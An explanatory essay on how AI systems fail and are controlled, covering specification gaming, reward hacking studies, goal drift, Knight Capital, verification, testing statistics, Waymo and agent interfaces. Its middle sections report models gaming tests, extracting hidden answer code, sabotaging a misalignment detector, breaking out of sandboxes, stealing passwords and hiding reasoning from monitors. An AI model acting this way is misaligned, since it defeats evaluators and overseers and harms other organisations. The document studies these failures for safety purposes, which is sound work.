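A standing rule document applies to every task. The shortest kind is the system prompt, which the developer places before every conversation. Anthropic and OpenAI also publish much longer documents about how their models should behave. A mistake in a standing document can affect every user at once. Ezell and colleagues recount that in May 2025 someone changed the system prompt of xAI's chatbot Grok to prescribe an answer on one political topic. Grok then brought up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations.

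Most language-model agents have several of these goals at once. The invoice agent's goals come from the rewards used to train its model, the rules its developer added and the company's instruction. Developers train models to prioritize the developer's rules over the user's requests when they conflict.

### The cleaning robot

Let V(x) be how good outcome x is to the person who set the goal, and M(x) the score that the written measure gives it. The person wants a high V, but the system selects for a high M. This is harmless as long as the outcomes with the highest M also have a high V. Specification gaming occurs when the system finds an outcome with a high M but not a high V. Anthropic describes it as satisfying the letter of the training but not necessarily its spirit. When M is a training reward, researchers usually call this reward hacking, and many now use that name for any such behaviour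 by a language model. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) traces the problem to the compression of many wishes into a single score.

Suppose a cleaning robot earns one point for every unit of dirt it collects, and 10 units lie on the floor. It scores 10 if it cleans the floor once and stops, but 50 if it keeps emptying its bin onto the floor and collects the same dirt five times. The floor ends up no cleaner, and with more time the robot could score 1,000. Even a simple robot could learn this. If it empties its bin by accident during training and then earns extra points for collecting the dirt again, the training program makes it more likely to empty its bin in future.

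The owner can repair the measure by paying for the fall in visible dirt. Let dₜ be the amount of dirt that a camera sees after step t, and let the reward for that step be dₜ₋₁ − dₜ. Over T steps the rewards add up to

(d₀ − d₁) + (d₁ − d₂) + … + (d_T₋₁ − d_T) = d₀ − d_T

Emptying the bin now subtracts as many points as collecting the dirt again adds, so five rounds bring 50 − 40 = 10 points, the same as cleaning once.

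The repaired measure still fails if the robot pushes the dirt under a rug, because the camera then shows a clean floor and the robot again scores 10. If the owner also deducts 0.1 points per minute to encourage quick work, the robot scores 9.5 for hiding the dirt, which takes 5 minutes, but only 8 for collecting it, which takes 20.

A stricter owner could also weigh the bin at the end and base the reward on either the fall in visible dirt or the amount in the bin, whichever is lower. The table compares the three measures before any deduction for time. The plant pot holds 10 units of loose soil.

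| Behaviour | Dirt left in the room | Paid per unit collected | Paid for fall in visible dirt | Paid for the lower of fall and bin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean once | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Collect the same dirt five times | 0 | 50 | 10 | 10 |
| Push the dirt under the rug | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Tip over the plant pot and clean up everything | 0 | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| Hide the dirt and collect soil from the pot | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

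The combined measure defeats the rug trick when it is used alone, but not when it is combined with the plant pot. If using both takes 10 minutes, it scores 9 points, while honest cleaning scores 8. Each repair has made gaming the measure harder but still possible.

Commercial developers face the same problem when they reward a model for pleasing its users. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made its GPT-4o model excessively flattering. According to Ezell and colleagues, the company suspected that a combination of changes was responsible, including greater use of user feedback, although each change had looked beneficial on its own. Users often approve of answers that agree with them, so their approval is an imperfect measure of how good an answer is, much as the amount of dirt collected is an imperfect measure of how clean a floor is.

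### How often current models do this

METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, found that specification gaming can make a test result almost meaningless. In June 2026 it tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR counted an attempt as cheating if the model exploited a bug in the test environment or used a strategy that the task disallowed. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often with Sol than with any other public model it had tested on the same harness.

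METR usually counts cheating as failure, which gave Sol a time horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 40. Discarding the cheating attempts raised the estimate to 71 hours, but it left several of the most informative long tasks without data and widened the interval to between 13 and 11,400 hours. Counting those attempts as successes gave more than 270 hours. METR considers none of these figures a robust measurement. The lowest probably understates what Sol can do, since the model might have solved some of those tasks honestly, while the highest includes tasks it passed only by cheating. METR judged from other evidence that Sol was not far ahead of its competitors. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, though METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

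*BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) contains tasks in which the shortcut was optional. In one, an agent has to predict a number for each record in a table from 50 measurements. The records come from sources such as devices or users, and each source adds its own fixed amount to the number. The same sources appear in the training data and the public test, so an agent can look up a source's average instead of using the measurements. This raises the public score but fails on a hidden test with new sources. Automated judges classified 57.1% of 1,258 runs with seven agents as reward hacking. The rate ranged from 20.8% for Kimi K2.5 to 76.1% for Claude Opus 4.6.

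In half of the runs, the researchers asked only for the best public score, so an agent that took the shortcut arguably did what it was told. In the other half, they added a rule against such shortcuts, but the rate of shortcut-taking fell only from 60.2% to 54.0%. Most of that drop came from GPT-5.4, whose rate fell by 24.4 percentage points, while DeepSeek V4 Pro took the shortcut more often with the rule than without it. In runs that both judges classified as reward hacking, six of the seven agents showed awareness of the shortcut at least 88% of the time, so lack of understanding doesn't explain most of these cases.

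Difficulty seems to matter too. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) gave coding models problems in an environment from which he had removed the answers. Nearly all the models still searched for them, mostly on the hardest problems. Some of the behaviour he counts, such as listing installed software, is also part of honest programming, so his results depend partly on how he interprets it.

Percentages from different tests can't be averaged into a general rate because they depend on the task, the harness, the opportunities to cheat and the rule for deciding what counts, as *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, explains. Comparisons within one test are more useful. In one cited by the survey, DeepSeek-V3 exploited loopholes in 0.6% of cases, and R1-Zero, a version with further reinforcement learning, did so in 13.9%. This suggests that reinforcement learning encourages the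 behaviour, though the comparison covers only one pair of models. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) found that models can behave this way without training on the task, getting high visible scores but poor results on hidden safety objectives in simple grid puzzles adapted for language models.

### What models learn from cheating

In November 2025, Anthropic published a study suggesting that a model's cheating on programming exercises can spread beyond them. CyberScoop's *New research finds that Claude breaks bad* reports that 21 researchers, some from the non-profit Redwood Research, started with a pretrained model and taught it to pass coding tests without solving the problems. The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* adds that they gave the model hints about how to cheat and then trained it in real programming environments.

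The model learned to cheat, as expected, but it also began to misbehave in ways that nobody had trained. When asked to help write code for the safety study itself, it produced a weakened tool for detecting misalignment (behaviour that conflicts with what a model's developers intend). In another test, the model received a message from a hacking group offering to free it from its restrictions in return for secret access to a system. It declined, but in its written reasoning it weighed the missed opportunity against the risk of being caught.

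The researchers then tried to correct the model with further training on human ratings of its answers. It behaved well in conversation afterwards, but *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that up to 70% of the misalignment remained on some agent tasks. A method called inoculation prompting worked better. During the training in which the model learned to cheat, the researchers told it that cheating was allowed. It still cheated, but the wider misalignment fell by 75 to 90%. Strict warnings against cheating made the misalignment worse. According to The Decoder, the theory is that a model that treats cheating as allowed no longer connects it with deception and sabotage, so learning to cheat does not lead to those behaviours.

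Because the study used hints and vulnerable exercises, it shows what may follow once a model has learned to cheat, but gives little evidence of how often ordinary training gets that far. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) replicated the main result on a different model, Llama-3.3-70B, using 103 coding problems with deliberately incorrect tests and five training runs per condition. Models that learned to cheat became more misaligned, while those trained on exercises without loopholes did not. Inoculation prompting also worked, though Jose and Stastny mention another replication that found no measurable benefit.

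They also tested whether a model could learn beforehand that cheating is acceptable, by training it on about 56,000 artificial documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way to find flaws. The model then spoke favourably of reward hacking, even under hostile questioning. But after it learned to cheat, it was more misaligned than models that had never seen the documents. A model's stated attitude to a goal is therefore weak evidence of how later training will change its behaviour.

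Inoculation can also hide a problem instead of removing it. In small experiments with ordinary fine-tuning, Dubiński and colleagues found that inoculated models passed standard tests but misbehaved when a prompt resembled the one used in training. In some cases, even a prompt with the opposite meaning triggered the misbehavior. The effect was weaker when models trained on their own outputs or on written reasoning, as Anthropic's models did.

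In a larger experiment, *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained a model the size of Anthropic's Opus series on 80 training environments that the company knew to be hackable. In simulated security tests, the model broke out of its restricted environment, stole passwords and attacked other organisations' systems to get an answer key. Before this training, the model never made unauthorised attacks. The trained model behaved well where there was no clear grader, so ordinary tests gave little warning. Unlike the 2025 study, this one found no sabotage of safety research. Both studies found that rewarded cheating can spread to other behaviour, but it is still unclear which behaviour it will spread to.

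### Goals that nobody set

The cleaning robot that dumps dirt is correctly pursuing a bad written goal. A system can also pursue a goal that nobody wrote. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a well-known example from a video game. Developers rewarded an agent for collecting a coin, which always lay at the right-hand end of the level. The agent learned to run to the right, which earned the full score during training, so nobody could have told from the score that it hadn't learned to look for the coin.

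Moving the coin shows whether the agent seeks it or just runs right, because only an agent that seeks the coin will turn round to reach it. The test for the robot is to compare its score with the state of the floor, since a high score and a dirty floor mean that the measure is wrong.

The two failures also need different repairs. A better reward function would stop the robot from dumping dirt, but it wouldn't help the coin agent, whose reward function was already right. That agent needs training levels with the coin in many places. Even then, developers can only vary the features they think of, and they can't simply read the learned goal from the weights. A bad measure can also produce an unwanted learned goal. In the 2026 experiment, 80 hackable environments rewarded the model for satisfying graders by any means available, although nobody had told it to do so.

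### Drift during long tasks

Goal drift occurs when a goal that was sound at the start of a task loses its effect along the way. As the record of a language-model agent's run grows, the instruction stating the goal makes up less and less of what the model reads. If the instruction takes up 50 tokens and every step adds 500, it is about 9% of the text after one step and 0.05% after 200. The instruction can still have a large influence, because training teaches models to give instructions priority. But the most recent text is full of details about the current sub-task, and an agent that began by paying invoices may end up pursuing the related goal of emptying the mailbox. It might then archive a disputed invoice to get it out of the way.

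Summaries make the problem worse. A model can take in only a limited amount of text, so harnesses often replace older parts of the record with a summary. If the company wrote "Pay every valid invoice by its due date, but ask before paying a new supplier" and the summary reads "Task: pay incoming invoices on time", the exception is lost. This happens without an attacker, and each later step is reasonable given the remaining text.

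The harness can keep the original instruction out of the summary and repeat it word for word at every step. This adds little overhead and prevents this loss. It does not help if the summary misstates a fact, for instance that a new supplier has already been approved.

### Controls and their limits

Rewarding the cleaning robot for the lower of two measures made it harder to fool, and a hidden test does something similar for software. In Prasad and colleagues' classification task, runs judged as reward hacking typically scored 25 percentage points lower in accuracy on the hidden test than on the public one, compared with half a point for other runs. The judges could see the hidden scores, so this is not independent proof. An extra measure stays informative only while nobody trains the system to satisfy it. For example, developers can monitor a model's written reasoning for plans to cheat,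 but Ezell and colleagues cite research in which penalising such reasoning led models to hide it. METR therefore approves of OpenAI's decision not to train against Sol's reasoning. It also warns that a future model with fewer visible faults could be more worrying, because it might have learned to avoid detection.

Hard constraints remove some outcomes altogether. A penalty is weaker because a large enough gain can outweigh it. If the robot earns a point per unit collected and loses 5 for tipping over the plant pot, the 10 units of soil still leave it 5 points ahead. No gain can outweigh a ban on touching plant pots. Yu (2026), in *From Goals to Aspects, Revisited*, describes constraints for software agents as lists of permitted folders, commands and internet addresses, which ordinary code checks before each action. Yu reports that the lists make agents less capable because they also block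 some useful actions. Constraints cover only what their author thought of, so a robot that may not touch plant pots can still tip over the ash bucket. Writing a constraint into the instruction without enforcing it may achieve little, as the six-point drop in *BAITBENCH* shows.

Stopping conditions limit how long a system can keep seeking a higher score. Yu uses a token budget, with a warning near the limit and a refusal above it. The cleaning robot could stop after collecting 10 units, but if only 8 are on the floor, it has a reason to dump 2 and collect them again. A fixed time limit avoids that problem but may leave the floor half clean. For the invoice agent, a sudden stop can be worse than a late one. If it stops after sending a payment but before recording it, the next run may pay again.

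When an instruction is unclear, an agent can refer the case to a person. The invoice agent can send the letter about the broken chairs to an employee and wait for a reply. This only helps when the agent detects that something is unclear. If its model confidently misreads "valid", the agent will not send a question. Questions also take up the attention that the agent was supposed to save, and an employee who receives 80 a day will start approving them without reading them.

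A more ambitious idea, associated with the computer scientist Stuart Russell, is to leave the system uncertain about its goal, so that asking follows from its own calculations. Suppose the cleaning robot finds a pile of papers. Throwing them away is worth 2 points if they are rubbish and costs 20 if they are the owner's notes, leaving them is worth 0, and a question costs half a point for the interruption. If the robot puts the chance that they are rubbish at 95%, the expected values are:

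- throw away: 0.95 × 2 − 0.05 × 20 = 0.9
- leave: 0
- ask, then act on the answer: 0.95 × 2 − 0.5 = 1.4

Asking is best, but at 99%, throwing the papers away is worth 1.78 and asking only 1.48, so the robot no longer asks. The method therefore depends on well-judged probabilities, because a robot that is wrongly certain will throw away the notes. Somebody still has to supply the starting probabilities and the list of things the owner might want. If the owner's real wish is not on that list, asking about the others will not reveal it.

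Developers can also remove loopholes from the training exercises, so that cheating never earns a reward. In Jose and Stastny's experiment, this was as effective as inoculation. But they had only 103 problems and knew where the loopholes were. Anthropic says reducing reward hacking in training becomes harder as models advance.

### Does a goal have to be complete?

These limits support the more general objection that nobody can fully specify a goal, and that a system optimising a written goal will therefore always go wrong somewhere. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* makes a similar argument, that training necessarily compresses human values into something simpler. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* calls the failures a structural consequence of giving capable models imperfect measures.

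The reply is that a bounded task doesn't need a complete goal. M and V have to agree only about outcomes the system can bring about. The heating controller's target of 20 degrees leaves out nearly everything people care about, but the controller can only switch a heater on and off in a room that stays between 5 and 30 degrees. If the company's payment software can pay only listed suppliers, and only the amounts of open orders, its goal doesn't have to forbid buying shares. If the open orders total 40,000 euros, the software can wrongly pay out at most that amount.

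The reply works for such systems as long as the bounds are real. METR's software tasks looked bounded, but Sol could read hidden source code, which the tasks' designers had not intended. A limit that exists only in the wording of the goal can fail along with the goal. In one of Qi and colleagues' simulations, the instructions ruled out targets outside the test, but the model attacked one anyway.

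The outcomes an agent can reach also change over time. When the company gives its agent a new tool or a more capable model, the same instruction may no longer be good enough.

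## Failures and controls in the code

The code of a current agent is made up of hand-written programs, the weights of a learned model, and the harness that runs the model and calls its tools. The harness is also hand-written, but it has its own row in the table because much of its behaviour depends on the model's output. Switching to a new model replaces most of the invoice agent's code at once, even if the company changes nothing else.

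| Code | What people can read | How they change it | What they can prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written program | every instruction | edit the faulty lines | that it meets an exact specification, if it is small enough |
| Weights of a learned model | the numbers, but hardly what they do together | train the model again | narrow properties of small models |
| Harness | every instruction, but not the model output it will have to handle | edit the faulty lines | limits that hold for any model output, such as a maximum number of steps |

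### Knight Capital

Readable code can still fail badly. On 1 August 2012, a software error cost the American broker Knight Capital more than $460 million. The details come from *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement order from the US stock-market regulator, the SEC. Knight neither admitted nor denied most of the order's findings.

Knight's order software split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to the exchanges. An older function called Power Peg had done the same job, with a counter that stopped it once the customer's order was filled. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its servers. In 2005 it moved the counter to another part of the software without retesting Power Peg. The function could then no longer stop by itself, but this did no harm while it remained unused.

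In July 2012, Knight wrote a new function for a New York Stock Exchange programme that would open on 1 August. It was meant to replace Power Peg, and it reused the flag (a yes-or-no marker in each order) that had once switched Power Peg on. Knight installed the new code in stages from 27 July, but a technician missed one of the eight servers. No second technician checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring it.

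When the market opened on 1 August, seven servers handled the flagged orders correctly. On the eighth server, the flag started Power Peg, which kept sending orders regardless of how many shares it had already traded. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to 4 million trades, or roughly 19,000 for each order. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. Its losses came from these positions.

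From about 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent staff 97 e-mails containing the words "Power Peg disabled", but Knight had not designed them as alerts and nobody acted on them. After the market opened, senior staff saw a huge position building up in an account with a $2 million limit, but the limit was not connected to anything that could stop an order. Engineers then tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly. Those servers also still had Power Peg on them, so more orders activated it and the losses grew.

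The SEC concluded that a simple double-check of the installation could have prevented the event, and that a retest in 2005 could have exposed the missing counter. Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, the SEC's first under its rule on brokers' access to markets (SEC, 2013).

Any programmer who opened the Power Peg file could have found the fault, but nobody had a reason to open it. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) describe a check they call innocuity, in which engineers must show that any code not needed to meet a requirement has no unacceptable effect. This check is easy to skip because most testing starts from what a program is supposed to do.

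### Brittleness, variation and opacity

Errors in a learned model can't be traced to a faulty line of code. A typical weakness is brittleness, which means that a small, irrelevant change in the input can spoil the result. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor et al., 2026) measures this by running the same tasks twice, the second time with reworded instructions, rearranged data fields or failing tools. The score is the second success rate divided by the first, capped at 1. If the invoice agent handled 90% of cases correctly when told to "pay" invoices and 72% when told to "settle" them, its robustness to rewording would be 0.8.

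Across 15 models released over two years and tested on two sets of tasks, accuracy rose clearly but reliability improved only a little. The overall reliability score gives equal weight to robustness, consistency between runs and the accuracy of a model's stated confidence, so a user who cares mostly about one of these should check that measure separately.

Learned models can also give different results on identical inputs. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran three openly available models on 500 real programming problems, with two harnesses and two settings for randomness. They repeated every combination ten times, for 60,000 attempts in total. For each combination, the best and worst of the ten runs differed by between 2.2 and 6.0 percentage points. Developers often announce improvements of 2 or 3 points after a single run, which may be due to chance.

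One of the two settings was temperature 0, which should have made the same input always produce the same output. A language model calculates a probability for every possible next token, and temperature determines how often the software picks a less likely one. At temperature 0, it always picks the most likely one. In practice, the results varied about as much as before. Computers round numbers, and the order in which the hardware adds them can change from run to run, so the sums can differ in their last digits. When two tokens are almost equally likely, this difference is enough to change which one is picked, and every later step builds on that choice. Runs often diverged within the first few percent of their text. For one model, temperature 0 also worsened the results, reducing the share of problems solved from 31.4% to 20.4% with one harness.

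At its recommended temperature and with the simpler harness, the strongest model solved 63.5% of the problems on an average attempt. In five attempts, it solved 76.2% of them at least once but only 49.1% every time, so its results varied on about 27% of the problems. If it had had the same 63.5% chance on every problem, it would have solved only about 10% of them all five times. It must therefore have been reliable on many problems and inconsistent on others, and an average score doesn't show which. All three models were smaller than the leading ones, and the strongest was more consistent than a weaker one, so the best current models may vary less.

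Variation between runs makes faults harder to investigate. If the invoice agent pays the wrong supplier, it may pay the right one when a developer repeats the case. A full record of the first run helps, but it doesn't show why the agent chose that supplier. Knight's engineers could eventually trace their losses to a misplaced counter, whereas a trace of a misread invoice would contain billions of correct multiplications and no single faulty step.

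Bloomfield and Rushby think the established methods for aircraft and nuclear plants do not carry over to learned components, because those methods require near-complete understanding of every critical component, which they consider infeasible for learned ones. According to the literature reviewed in *Concepts in Testing of Autonomous Systems*, code review and the testing of single components are also inadequate for learned models, because much of the models' behaviour comes from data rather than from code a reviewer can read.

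### What a proof covers

Formal verification means proving mathematically that code meets a specification for every permitted input. The heating controller is simple enough to verify on paper. The claim is that a room which starts at 18.5 degrees or more, but below 21, will stay in that range. The room formula simplifies to

next temperature = 0.9T + 0.5 + 2.5u

and there are two cases:

- If T is at least 18.5 but below 20, the heater is on. The next temperature is 0.9T + 3, which is at least 19.65 and below 21.
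- If T is at least 20 but below 21, the heater is off. The next temperature is 0.9T + 0.5, which is at least 18.5 and below 19.4.

In both cases the room is still in the range after one step, so the same argument applies to the next step and every step after that. Testing could check only some of the infinitely many temperatures that the proof covers. Engineers use software to construct and check similar proofs for longer programs.

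The proof assumes a correct thermometer, a working heater and a temperature of 5 degrees outside. If the thermometer reads 3 degrees low, the mathematics is still right but no longer describes the room. A proof also applies only to the version of the code it was written for. Even a correct proof of Knight's new function would not have applied to the eighth server, which didn't contain that function.

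Learned models are also difficult to verify because a proof needs an exact specification. Researchers have proved narrow properties of small neural networks, such as that changes below a certain size to a particular picture will not alter how a network classifies it. Nobody has an exact definition of a "valid" invoice that covers every letter a supplier might write, so there is no precise property to prove about how a language model should read invoices.

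### How many tests are enough

Without a proof, a developer can run the system many times and count the failures. Suppose that each trial fails with probability p, independently of the others. The chance of n trials in a row without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The higher p is, the less likely such a clean record becomes, and the 95% upper bound is the value of p at which its chance has dropped to 5%:

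(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

Here ln is the natural logarithm. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, which gives

p ≈ 3/n

After n trials without a failure, a developer can rule out failure rates above about 3/n, in the sense that any higher rate would produce such a record less than one time in twenty. The true rate may be far lower, or even zero.

To show that the invoice agent makes a wrong payment less than once in 10,000 invoices, the company needs 3 / 0.0001 = 30,000 trials without a wrong payment. At 100 invoices a day, that takes 300 days. If one trial fails, the upper bound on the error rate rises from 3/n to about 4.7/n, where n is the number of trials, and the company needs about 47,000 trials in total.

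*Driving to Safety*, a report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, applied the same reasoning to self-driving cars. Human drivers in the United States had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. If every mile counts as a trial, showing with 95% confidence that self-driving cars have no higher a death rate takes 3 / 0.0000000109, or about 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. Measuring the cars' death rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles.

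For airliners the target is about one catastrophic failure in a billion hours, and Bloomfield and Rushby calculate that showing this by testing alone would take around 115,000 years. Regulators can certify airliners because they don't rely on testing alone. If engineers know nothing else about a system, n hours without failure give it roughly a 50% chance of running another n hours without failure. If they are already 95% confident, from analysing the design, that it contains no dangerous faults, the same n hours support a forecast of about 10n hours without failure. Then 10,000 hours of tests are enough to support the first 100,000 hours in service, and experience from those hours supports the forecast for the next period.

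Proof and testing therefore work best together. But the tenfold gain depends on understanding the design, so Bloomfield and Rushby doubt that it applies to learned components. Developers of learned models have to rely more on testing, although it is a slow way to establish very low failure rates.

### When the trials are not independent

The 3/n rule can be badly misleading if the trials resemble one another. Suppose the company tests its agent on 30,000 invoices from only 30 suppliers, each with its own fixed layout. If the agent's success depends on the layout, the company has effectively run only 30 trials. The bound is then about 3/30, so up to one new supplier in ten might have a layout that the agent misreads.

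The trials must also match the conditions of use. In an engineers' mailing-list discussion of the RAND calculation, Thomas (2016) added in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take* that the test miles must cover the same range and frequency of conditions as the miles people drive. A million miles on dry, empty roads are little evidence of how well a system drives in snow. Ordinary trials would also miss a backdoor created by poisoned training data.

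Repairs cause a subtler problem. If developers correct the code after every failed test and run the same tests again, the system will eventually pass them all, but the final clean run is no longer a fair sample. They need new tests. A change to the code also raises doubts about the earlier results. With a hand-written program, a developer can sometimes show that an edit affects only one function and keep the evidence about the rest. New weights can change any behaviour, so the count has to start again from zero. (A system that rewrites its own code would raise this question with every change.)

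### The driverless record so far

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, reports 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel up to June 2026, almost the distance that Kalra and Paddock calculated. At the 2013 national fatality rate, human drivers would have caused about three deaths over that distance.

That record does not yet show that Waymo matches human drivers on deaths, because it includes at least one fatal collision. In January 2025, according to the television reporter Shaban, a speeding car hit a line of stopped vehicles in San Francisco, including an empty Waymo, and a passenger in another car died. Nobody blamed the Waymo, but the human rate counts every death regardless of blame, so a fair comparison must include this one. With one death, the distance required rises to about 435 million miles. In August 2026, *Waymo involved in a fatal accident in Dallas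 (not at fault)* (Alvarez, 2026) reported a second such case, in which another vehicle threw a pedestrian into the path of an unoccupied Waymo. Waymo says it has too few miles to judge deaths separately.

The evidence on injuries is much stronger, because injuries are more common. Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths than human drivers would have had in the same areas, or about 3 crashes instead of an expected 58. It has published its data, and its method has been peer-reviewed. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), an independent study by the insurance-industry institute IIHS, supports the general finding. It examined about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 and found 81% fewer injury crashes. It also found 68% fewer crashes of the kind that people would normally report to the police, though the researchers had to judge which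 crashes belonged in that group. In Austin, where the sample was small, the rate was 4% higher than for human drivers. The institute could not calculate rates for other companies, because only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage.

These results apply to the conditions in which the cars drove. Waymo's comparison leaves out motorways, and its cities get hardly any snow. Quartz (2026) notes that the cars use only urban roads that the company has mapped beforehand. Waymo also combines the miles from all its software releases, since each release alone would have too few. A fault in the newest release could therefore go unnoticed in the average.

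A fault in the code matters more than one human driver's bad habit, because every car running that code has the fault. After a Waymo struck a child near an elementary school on 23 January 2026, NHTSA (2026), the US road-safety regulator, opened an inquiry covering one generation of the driving system, in an estimated 3,067 cars. Crash statistics also miss dangerous behaviour when the car hits nobody, which can happen when a car passes a school bus. NTSB's *Automated Driving Systems Investigations*, the US accident investigators' list of cases, includes a Waymo that did this in Austin on 12 January 2026.

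### Releasing and repairing code

**Review** by a second person costs little and might have saved Knight $460 million. It works for programs and for the harness because the reviewer can compare the old and new versions line by line. After retraining, almost every weight may be different, so comparing the old and new weights isn't useful. Reviewers also tend to look where they expect trouble. Before 2012, Knight's compliance staff had mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked, without asking what would happen if the order software malfunctioned.

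**Staged release** means giving a new version to a few users or machines first, so that a fault does limited damage. Knight installed its code in stages, but the stages ended before the exchange's new programme opened, so the new function had not yet handled any customer orders. The first stage also has to be large enough to reveal uncommon errors. If the company sends 100 of its 10,000 invoices through a new model and sees no errors, it has only ruled out error rates above about 3%, so the full set could still produce about 300 wrong payments.

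**Version control** keeps every version of the code and a record of each change. With this record, a simple program could have compared the files on Knight's eight servers and found the server that differed within seconds. Version control also allows **rollback**, the return to an earlier version. Knight's attempt failed because incoming orders still carried the new flag, which the old code interpreted differently. A rollback is safe only if the earlier code works with the current data and settings. For a learned model, this means storing the weights together with the harness, instructions and tools that worked with them. A company that rents its model from a supplier can roll back only while the supplier still offers the old version. Rollback also doesn't reverse past actions, so the company would still have to recover any wrong payments.

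**Retraining** is the usual repair for a learned model, but is much less precise than editing a line of code. Suppose further training lowers the invoice model's error rate on photographed invoices from 20% to 8% but raises its rate on typed ones from 1% to 2%. If half the invoices are photographs, the average error rate falls from 10.5% to 5%. If only 5% are photographs, it rises from about 2% to 2.3%. Retraining can therefore help one company and slightly harm another, so developers need to retest what already worked as well as what they meant to fix.

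**Inspecting a model's internals** might eventually make repairs more precise. Researchers can record the values a model calculates while it reads an invoice and train a probe, a small program that predicts from these values whether the invoice is forged. A successful probe shows that the information is present in the model, but not that it influences the payment. Researchers can test this by altering the values and checking whether the model's decision changes. Each experiment examines one property that somebody thought of, so inspection can reveal a fault but can't rule out others. Until it can, Bloomfield and Rushby recommend relying as little as possible on the learned model and surrounding it with simpler guards that engineers can verify by conventional means.

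## Failures and controls at the interface

The simple guards that Bloomfield and Rushby recommend have to check an action before it takes effect, so engineers usually build them into the interface. The interface is, in effect, two lists, one of what the system can observe and one of what it can do. The invoice agent's list of actions, for example, includes paying money into any account the bank will accept. A fault in the data, the goal or the code can do harm outside the system only through a listed action, so the list of actions is a good place to set limits. But if the lists are wrong, the system will fail even when its other parts are sound.

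### One robot action

Lima, Vinci and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI for Robot Control*, connected a language model to Mobipick, a wheeled robot with one arm and a camera near the gripper. The model can't drive the motors directly. It chooses among eight actions: navigate, move the arm, perceive, pick, place, insert, listen and speak. To pick up a multimeter (an electrical measuring device), the system goes through these steps:

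1. The model receives a summary of what the robot has perceived, for example that the multimeter is on table 1.
2. It outputs one action with its details, here "pick" and "multimeter". The software rejects anything in the wrong form.
3. Conventional robot software works out a grasp and a path for the arm, and moves the motors.
4. That software returns a short text, such as "success" or the reason for a failure.
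5. The model requests a new summary and checks for outside events before choosing the next action.

The confirmation in the last two steps can be wrong. The robot cannot directly sense whether its gripper is holding something, so the model has to track this from earlier reports. The summary also goes out of date as soon as somebody moves an object. Sometimes the model explained how to do a feasible task but stopped without moving the robot. The team added another model that reads the log and prompts the first one to continue in such cases.

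Lima and colleagues ran four experiments with Mobipick and three with a simulated farm robot called Valdemar as demonstrations, and they reported no success rates. Mobipick usually managed to put a multimeter into a box and carry the box to another table, but it occasionally put the box down without checking for free space. In another experiment, a user asked for any tool that could drive screws. The model chose a screwdriver over a power drill, although its instructions described the screwdriver as harder to grasp, and the planned movement would have driven the arm into the table. The user pressed the emergency stop, and the model registered that the arm no longer worked and waited. When the user released the stop, the robot tried to pick up the screwdriver again, until the user asked for the drill instead.

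The robot refused impossible requests, such as flying to Paris. Lima and colleagues say it behaved safely in these tests because it was restricted to valid commands. However, "pick the screwdriver" was also a valid command, and a closed list of actions doesn't help when the details of a permitted action make it dangerous.

### One payment with a lost reply

Suppose the invoice agent's harness sends the bank a request to pay the furniture supplier, and the connection fails after the bank has moved the money but before its confirmation arrives. The harness reports to the model only that no answer came, as it would if the request had never reached the bank. If the agent pays again, it may send the supplier another 1,200 euros, and if it doesn't, the invoice may stay unpaid. Even a much better model could only guess which had happened, because it would receive the same text in both cases.

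Wang (2026), in *Callability Is Not Operability*, calls this operational ambiguity and describes two ways to remove it. The interface can let the agent look up what happened, for instance with a tool that lists recent payments, or it can make the same next step safe in both cases. If every payment request carries a unique number and the bank ignores repeated numbers, the agent can send the request again. Engineers call such an operation idempotent. The number must identify the invoice, not the attempt, because the bank would treat a retry with a new number as a new payment.

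To measure how much such features matter, Wang compared pairs of runs that differed only in the interface, keeping the task, the simulated service and its starting state, the failure and the language model the same. The runs covered three models (Qwen 3.7 Plus, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol) and six kinds of task, and gave 2,385 rows of results. Wang judged the outcomes from the final state of the service and a log of events, not from the model's own report.

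| Feature added to the interface | Failure that Wang caused | Change, in percentage points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resuming an interrupted call | the call breaks off | recoveries up 100 | same result in every pair |
| Progress saved outside the running program | the program loses its own record | recoveries up 100 | same result in every pair |
| Protection against repeated effects | the reply is lost after the effect | duplicate effects down 56.9 | 37.5 to 76.4 |
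| Stronger checks before a change | a record or permission has changed since the plan | unsafe changes down 50.0 | 30.6 to 68.1 |
| Looking up the real result | the reply misreports the outcome | wrong final claims down 27.8 | 18.1 to 37.5 |

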